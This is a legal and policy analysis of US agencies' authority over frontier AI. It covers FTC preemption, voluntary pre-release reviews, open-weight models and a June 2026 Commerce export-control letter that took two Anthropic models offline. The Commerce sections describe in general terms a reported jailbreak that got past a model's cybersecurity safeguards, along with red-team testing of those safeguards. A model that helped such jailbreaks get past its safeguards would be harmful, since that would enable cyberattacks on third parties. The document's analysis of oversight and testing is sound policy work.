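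The current FTC isn't looking for cases of this kind anyway. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the agency set aside its order in December 2025 because it decided the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the law doesn't allow the agency to condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it. A complaint about a frontier model's hacking ability would rest on that kind of potential misuse. A future commission could take the opposite view without a change in the statute.

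### Medical devices and vehicles

Regulators of particular industries have much firmer powers over AI, but only inside those industries.

The FDA regulates medical devices, which include products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease". It has cleared more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical images. The FDA can demand evidence before these products are sold, a power no agency has over frontier models, and since 2022 Congress has let it approve a device's future software changes in advance. But its authority depends on the product's intended use, which is determined largely by what the manufacturer says the product is for. A program sold for finding tumors is therefore a device, while a general chatbot usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

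The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and can require manufacturers to recall defective ones. It doesn't approve cars before sale. A standard must be "stated in objective terms", which is hard to do for a driving system that learned from examples. But NHTSA has acted quickly by other means. In June 2021 it ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It did this without a notice-and-comment rulemaking, because its statute already let it demand safety information from manufacturers. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their Autopilot software.

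Courts today would probably uphold agencies' use of these powers. The statutes are explicit, the agencies have used them for decades, and an AI system that steers a car is plainly part of the car. These powers don't cover a model that can break into a corporate network, because it is neither a device nor a vehicle. An agency could regulate the model only after somebody had built it into a product the agency already oversees, such as a scanner or a truck, so the same model on a criminal's laptop would have no regulator.

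### Can agencies block state AI laws?

The doctrines that limit an agency's power to regulate also limit its power to deregulate. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's attempt to exempt every long-distance telephone company except AT&T from filing its rates. The FCC could "modify" the filing requirement, but the Court held that this power didn't extend to abolishing it for most of the companies it covered. The later major questions cases drew on that decision. An agency that stops enforcing a law is harder to challenge, as with Rytr, but it needs authority from Congress to stop a state from enforcing state law.

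According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and Congress then left similar language out of the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that turned to the agencies instead. It directed the FTC to explain within 90 days when the FTC's own statute preempts (overrides) state law.

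Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The request rests on the theory that if a developer must alter a model's truthful answers to comply, the state is forcing it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, doubted that the FTC had the power to override state laws on this basis. In March the advocacy group TechFreedom, where Jung works, urged the FTC to take public comment before issuing the policy statement. In its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), TechFreedom objected that the White House expected states to give way to a mere policy statement.

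The FTC missed the deadline but asked for comments, which were due on July 31, 2026. Most of its proposed statement concerns companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue developers that secretly steer a model's answers away from what users ask for or reasonably expect and toward the developers' own aims, including ideological ones. The FTC wrote so little about preemption that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warned that the passage might mislead courts and companies.

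It also left companies a way to comply with both federal and state law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that a company could apparently do so by telling users, clearly and persistently, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they might expect. This defeats the strongest version of the preemption argument, because a company that can obey both laws doesn't face a conflict between them. The other arguments for preemption look no stronger. The FTC Act has no clause that overrides state consumer law, and the two have coexisted for decades. A policy statement binds nobody, and after *Loper Bright* a court would give it Skidmore weight at most. Even under Chevron, the Supreme Court refused in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) to defer to the FDA's claim, in the preamble to a rule, that federal law overrode state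 lawsuits.

The FCC began earlier and has a weaker case. According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in September 2025 that the agency might be able to block "heavy handed" state AI laws, though experts doubted it. The FCC then added a question about AI to a broader inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. It relied on a 1996 provision against state rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from offering a telecommunications service. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general replied in December that blocking AI laws would exceed the FCC's authority, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. In the December order, Trump also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

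The attorneys general are very probably right. A state law about what a chatbot tells job applicants doesn't prevent anyone from laying cable. The FCC is also bound by the decision that broadband is an information service, over which it has little power. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* makes this point, and *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) supports it. In that case, an appeals court let the FCC repeal its own net neutrality rules but not forbid the states to write theirs, because an agency can't override the states with a power it says it doesn't have. Congress's two refusals in 2025 also count against the FCC under the major questions doctrine.

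The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, removing the main example in Trump's order. A proposed statement and a question in an inquiry also give judges very little to rule on.

### The June 2026 order and voluntary reviews

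The Trump administration sought to examine frontier models before their release without claiming any power to require it. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", expressly disclaims any mandatory license or clearance. It gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026), and the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

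The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration and suggests that the new framework may build on that work.

Agreements like these avoid nearly all the limits that the Supreme Court has placed on agencies since 2022. Judges ask whether Congress gave an agency the power to impose a duty, and here the agency imposes none. It needs only the authority to spend money and staff time on testing, and that authority is old and uncontroversial. A developer that has agreed to a test has little reason to sue over it, and a rival would struggle to show that the test had injured it. Voluntary review is also faster than rulemaking. If a new danger appears, testers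 can change a benchmark within days, while the shortest usual comment period for a rule is 30 days, which is as long as the entire review window. However, outsiders can't check a classified benchmark or comment on it.

But a developer can refuse to sign. One that has signed can release its model when the 30 days are up, whatever the testers found, and it can leave the program if it thinks a competitor is gaining from the delay. The government can't make it repair a fault. Nor does a review before release cover a model that the company keeps for its own use. (A developer that does take part has to be honest, since lying to federal officials is a crime.)

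How voluntary the review is in practice depends on what happens to companies that refuse. The government is a large customer of AI companies and has other powers over them, including export controls, so they may find it hard to decline a White House request. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a signal that developers of models with advanced cyber abilities may need to coordinate more closely with the government. If officials threatened a developer for refusing, the developer could argue in court that the review was compulsory, and the government would then need a statute to support it. The risk for the public is that a threatened company may comply quietly instead, so no judge hears the case.

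### Open-weight models as a test

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A review of each existing power supports that conclusion.

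| Existing power | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act surveys | Commerce can require a report but can't delay publication | Commerce can question the developer, who no longer controls the model |
| FTC Act | The FTC can sue if it learns of the plan and can show likely injury | The FTC can punish false claims or careless release but can't recall the copies |
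| Device and vehicle laws | No power over the model itself | The FDA and NHTSA can regulate products built on it |
| Voluntary review | CAISI can test the model if the developer agrees | CAISI can test the model without anyone's permission |

The last entry is an advantage of openness. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 by downloading them, without any agreement, but it tested them too late to affect their release. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so government controls work only if applied at the right chokepoint.

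An agency that used a general statute to forbid publication inside the United States would face the same major questions problem as one that required approval before release. The government would have a somewhat stronger case for restricting foreign models, since the doctrine may not apply to foreign affairs statutes. In July 2026 people in Washington were talking about banning Chinese models, an idea that Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) attacked. Such a ban could still fail because of the statute's wording. The emergency statute behind Trump's tariffs doesn't let a President block "informational materials" from abroad, and judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether a file of weights counts as informational material is an open question.

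Rules on open weights also raise a First Amendment problem that other AI rules mostly avoid. The First Amendment protects publishing, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that encryption source code is protected speech because programmers use code to communicate ideas to each other. A court could treat model weights differently, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building procedural safeguards into any licensing system anyway. The classic list of safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to enforce a ban, and bear the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. None of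 the domestic statutes in the table contains a licensing procedure for weights, let alone one with those safeguards, and an agency can't be confident that a court would let it create one.

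## What happened when Commerce stopped two AI models in a day?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory license for frontier models. Commerce used export control law, which Congress has exempted from most of the APA. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide that night, and Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. No court ruled on whether Commerce had the power to do this. On an ordinary reading of the statute, it probably didn't, at least for people who only used the models over the internet. But because of the APA exemption, a challenger could still have lost even with the better reading of the statute.

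### Eighteen days in June

According to Fortune (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic thought it too risky to release widely. On June 9 Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block some questions about cybersecurity and biology. The stronger Claude Mythos 5 was not sold to the general public.

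Another company then warned senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Press reports named the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export either model to any country or to transfer it to any "foreign person", roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement covered transfers inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened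 Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market research group. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating them, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

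Commerce restored access to the models in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and he lifted the requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He didn't mention Fable 5. On June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

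### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

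Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The model found minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic admitted that someone probably would in time, but argued that no developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

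Outsiders could do little to check these accounts because the government published no evidence while the controls lasted. According to the R Street Institute, a security researcher who reviewed the findings sided with Anthropic, saying the testers had asked what ordinary defenders ask. The quick withdrawal is consistent with both accounts, since Anthropic may have repaired a serious fault or Commerce may have concluded that the fault was never serious.

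Officials may also have worried about Anthropic's partners. Semafor reported that the government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "diversion risks" in the June 26 letter, meaning the risk that a product reaches a forbidden user through a permitted one. Diversion is a much more conventional reason for an export control than a jailbreak, but it doesn't explain why Commerce applied the control to every foreigner.

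### Why Commerce could act so quickly

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of commercial goods, software and technology that could also serve a military purpose. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

The Act exempts the government's work under it from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions (50 U.S.C. 4821). The APA already excuses foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, so the loss of judicial review matters more. A company that objects to an export control can't bring the usual APA suit claiming that the agency acted arbitrarily or misread the law.

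The regulations also let BIS require a single company to get a license for a given export by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect when the company receives it. Commerce normally uses these letters to restrict exports to particular buyers, such as a Chinese chip factory, and doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters often come before a public rule. In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD received notices limiting exports of their advanced chips, and on October 7 BIS issued a public rule for the whole industry, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). In Anthropic's case, Commerce withdrew the letter without issuing a general rule.

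Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority that Lutnick cited. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. These controls can apply worldwide, and the statute gives is-informed letters as an example. But they cover only technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. The exemption in section 4821 doesn't remove that requirement, because the requirement comes from the Act itself and not from the APA.

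The other was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a license for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can do this immediately, without consulting anyone. But the regulation is limited to those intelligence services, and Lutnick's letter applied equally to people outside them, such as a Canadian programmer.

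Commerce therefore seems to have combined the breadth of one provision with the speed of the other. It could defend the breadth by arguing that a foreign spy can log in from anywhere under a false name, so no narrower rule would keep the model away from him. That is a reasonable point about the internet, but if judges accepted it, a regulation about a short list of countries would cover every online service a spy might want to use.

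### Is using a model remotely an export?

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under the Act, exports include sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner within the country (a "deemed export").

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks it applies most clearly to the model's weights. If an Anthropic engineer who is a French citizen handles the weights in San Francisco, the company is arguably releasing technology to France. But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would mostly have affected the company's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

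He also suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. To justify blocking every answer on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, a point the two sides disputed.

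Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but doesn't see the weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology doesn't amount to a release. Commerce might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code is a deemed export, but giving him the finished program is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from the program to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for access to a chatbot.

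The essay also suggests that the regulations might not have applied to Anthropic because they exempt software that a company has widely disseminated. This argument is less convincing because Anthropic let many people use Fable without giving any of them a copy.

Commerce's earlier positions also count against it. Mayer Brown notes that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, had told Congress that existing controls don't cover remote access. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, but BIS's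 long-held view is better evidence, and cloud companies had relied on it for years.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at its legal basis. He too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay was written with access to the letter's text, which restricted the models themselves and didn't name any dangerous output or controlled item. Commerce's argument is good for foreign employees who handle weights but poor for hundreds of millions of users.

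### What a court could have done

*Loper Bright* would normally help a challenger with a good argument about what the statute means. But that decision rests on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections from which Congress exempted export controls. A challenger can still ask a judge to stop an official who acts with no legal power at all, but the test is severe, and the Supreme Court described this kind of claim as a Hail Mary pass in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over forced labor. The company had to show that Commerce had plainly gone beyond its powers and broken a clear and specific command in the statute.

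Export control law is therefore more favorable to the government than *Chevron* was. *Chevron* required an agency's reading to be reasonable, but here Commerce could win with a reading that most judges would reject, as long as nothing in the Act clearly forbade it. "Export" is a flexible word, and the Act defines it only by what it includes. A challenger would have had a better chance with an argument based on the process in section 4817, because a duty to consult other departments and the public looks like a clear command. Commerce would have answered that it could rely solely on the military intelligence regulation.

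The major questions doctrine would have helped somewhat, but probably not enough. Commerce had never before controlled access to an AI model, the stakes were enormous, and the order deprived Americans of a product under a law about foreigners. But *Learning Resources* left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs statutes, and most of the justices seem unlikely to apply it to one. The government could also argue that it never stopped any American from using Fable, and that Anthropic chose to cut off their access. Even a judge who thought the question was major might conclude that acting without statutory authorization isn't the same as violating a statutory command.

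The Constitution applies even to government actions that the APA doesn't cover. Judges in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon disagreed about how far to trust the government on national security. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind that decision "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*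 reports. An appeal over the export letter would probably have gone to the same court.

A company can also disobey and defend itself later. If Commerce fines it, the Act provides a hearing and then ordinary review under the APA, where *Loper Bright* would apply. But a willful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual, so few executives would test the meaning of "export" this way.

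Anthropic complied with the letter and didn't sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed a case in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities. Legion called the harm to its business "existential" and asked the court to cancel the order. It claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials.

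Legion dropped the suit in July, after access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, gives the company's view that any business built on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling. Nobody asked the court to do that here, so Commerce can use the same theory again without a precedent against it.

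### No standard for the next developer

The letter worked faster than any rule could. Anthropic shut the models down less than seven hours after receiving it, while OSHA's quickest standard took 15 months. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, shutting them down that quickly could have prevented serious attacks.

The government told other developers little afterwards, and speed doesn't explain why. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817 and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Lutnick's June 26 letter didn't settle the last question. He wrote that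 "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but he didn't describe the safeguards or the protocols, so other developers couldn't work out from the letter how to avoid a similar restriction.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said BIS needs the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy Departments for a license, but not for an is-informed letter. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing office. His answer on the review is correct about is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could also rely on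 section 4817, which has its own procedure.

It is harder to tell whether the government treated AI companies evenly. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, a consistent policy would have covered it too. The government reportedly had no plans for that, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. None of this shows why Lutnick acted. Anthropic was soon not the only company under pressure, because on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners at the government's request. But OpenAI could plan its release around that request, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

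The letter also put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary reviews. Asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the June 2 order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to take that possibility seriously, even if it believes BIS would be exceeding its powers.

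Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in criticizing this order. Still, Commerce could have supplied much of what the order lacked in little time. Lutnick could have attached the test results to the letter, in classified form if necessary, and listed what Anthropic had to fix. A public rule for the whole industry could have followed within weeks, as one did after the notices to Nvidia and AMD.

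### The November chip rule

In November 2026 BIS used the same law to act quickly but more openly. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips were renting time on them in data centers abroad. BIS filed an interim final rule to restrict these rentals on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

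The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licenses for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American companies. BIS attached the main restriction to the chips, which physically cross a border, so it avoided the hardest question in the Anthropic case and did not have to claim that renting a computer is an export.

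The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a public rule that explains what BIS is trying to prevent and exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. It sets a numerical threshold for computing power and gives data centers already serving the affected companies 90 days to get a license. Companies can object to the threshold in comments, and they know their competitors face the same one. But they will find it no easier to sue than Anthropic would have, because the same APA exemption applies.

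The three days between filing and effect do not include the time it took to write the rule. The House had passed its bill on remote access ten months earlier, and people had known about the gap even longer. The exemption removes the public steps of a rulemaking, but officials still have to agree on what they want. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote this rule, which suggests the agreement had to come from outside Commerce.

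Rules made this way are also easy to abandon. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued another interim final rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS didn't formally remove it until the chip rule of November 2026, so the entry for model weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. But nobody was enforcing that entry, and it would not have covered ordinary users.

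Mayer Brown suggests a way to combine the letter's speed with some of the chip rule's openness. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent classification. In January 2020, it used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. The control took effect immediately, and comments came afterwards. BIS could also use the category for models that pass a published test of hacking ability, so every developer would know which models were controlled. That would fix the lack of a standard but not the weakness in Commerce's legal theory, because a license requirement for exporting a model is of little use if people using it from abroad aren't receiving an export.

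## Do emergency powers offer a faster route?

Some agencies have used emergency powers to act within days. But outside export control law, Congress has given no agency an emergency power over frontier models themselves. An agency could otherwise use emergency powers only if an AI system endangered something the agency already oversees, such as the power grid or the stock market. The danger would also have to be sudden, and a slow rise in what models can do would rarely qualify.

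### Three kinds of emergency power

The Administrative Procedure Act's good cause exception lets an agency issue a rule without notice and comment, but it doesn't expand the agency's authority. An agency with no power over AI models can't use the exception to regulate them, even when the need is urgent.

Some agencies also have emergency powers under their own statutes. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order immediately if it sees an air safety emergency. Congress has already chosen the subject each power covers, and it usually sets a test that the agency must meet to use the power.

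The President can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 by sending Congress a proclamation and publishing it in the Federal Register. The declaration may allow the President to use powers in other statutes, which often have their own limits, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the President can veto that, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

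A President who declared an AI emergency would still need a statute to act under. The most likely candidate is IEEPA, the law behind the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in *Learning Resources*. The power Trump relied on covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it could support an order against a foreign company that had bought stolen model weights, but not one against an American developer releasing its own model at home. In August 2026 the Court of International Trade ruled that Trump could still use IEEPA to end a duty-free exemption for low-value imports, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

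### Two vaccine rules, two results

On September 9, 2021, President Biden announced a plan to get more Americans vaccinated against COVID-19. Two agencies carried it out with rules published on November 5 without taking comments first. OSHA required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure each worker either got vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities that took Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule by six votes to three and let the HHS rule take effect by five votes to four, with only Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority both times.

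OSHA relied on its power to issue an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect on publication (Congressional Research Service, 2022). OSHA must show that workers face a "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The Supreme Court majority in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) held that OSHA's statute covers the dangers of work, whereas people can catch COVID at home, at school or wherever else they gather. The rule applied to about 84 million people and treated lifeguards the same as medics. The majority said OSHA could have written a narrower rule for researchers who handle the virus, or for people who work in especially crowded places.

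The majority expressly took no view on whether OSHA had shown a grave danger, and it declined to weigh the government's estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives. OSHA lost even though the judges never questioned that there was an emergency.

HHS had a better statute for its purpose, because Congress had let it set requirements that it "finds necessary" for patients' health and safety. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court majority thought the vaccine rule fit those words neatly. The majority cited HHS's older rules on infection control and noted that health workers around the country ordinarily had to be vaccinated against diseases such as measles and hepatitis B.

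The distinction between the two cases is less clear than this suggests. HHS had never required a vaccine before, and Justice Thomas, in dissent, called its legal basis a "hodgepodge" of provisions. The majority answered that HHS had never faced an infection problem on this scale. That reasoning is useful for AI because it lets an agency respond to a new danger with a new measure within a subject it has always handled. In the OSHA case, the majority counted the lack of precedent against the agency because it saw general public health as outside OSHA's work.

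If attackers began to exploit an AI tool that hospitals use to schedule operations, HHS could order hospitals to disconnect it under the same power, and the order would probably survive a court challenge. OSHA would probably lose in court if it told every large employer to stop using frontier models because of a danger that exists everywhere.

### What counts as good cause?

HHS also had to defend its decision to skip notice and comment. It said further delay would endanger patients because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was coming. The states that sued replied that vaccines had been available for ten months, and that HHS had taken two more months to write the rule after Biden announced it. The Supreme Court sided with HHS, holding that the need to act before the winter flu season was a specific enough reason and that two months was not too long to prepare a 73-page rule.

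Justice Alito pointed out in dissent that the Supreme Court has never precisely defined good cause. Lower courts have said they read the exception narrowly and accept it only reluctantly. One appeals court requires the agency to "point to something specific" showing how the delay for notice and comment would cause a particular harm. Alito thought HHS had failed this test because of its own delays. He also warned that officials would learn from the case that they can regulate first and take comments later.

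The APA lets agencies skip notice and comment for three reasons, which courts treat differently. The procedure is "unnecessary" when a rule is too minor for the public to care about. It is "contrary to the public interest" when announcing a rule in advance would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, as when news of a coming price freeze makes sellers raise their prices. An AI agency would usually have to argue that the procedure is "impracticable", meaning that the agency could not follow it and still deal with an imminent threat.

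Two decisions from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, show how judges apply that word. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the court upheld rules that let the FAA take away the licenses of pilots whom security officials considered a threat. The government had issued the rules without comment 16 months after the September 11 attacks, but the court accepted that waiting could have put passengers in danger. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the court threw out a rule that let truck engine makers pay a penalty instead of meeting a pollution limit. EPA had skipped comment because one manufacturer, Navistar, was about to run out of the credits that let it keep selling its engines. The court saw no threat to safety or the environment and blamed Navistar's trouble on the company's own choices.

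An agency that already had power over AI releases could probably show good cause to skip public comment if it learned on Monday that a developer planned to publish the weights of a dangerous model that Friday. Nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public, so a month of comments would defeat the purpose of the rule. The agency would have a much weaker case if it said only that AI is advancing quickly, because that reason would apply at any time and would let it skip comment on every AI rule.

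Agencies skip the proposal stage more often than judges' warnings suggest. GAO found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them, most often by claiming good cause. Congress had set deadlines for some of those rules, and many were probably not worth challenging in court, but a rule that stopped a frontier model from going on sale would be worth challenging.

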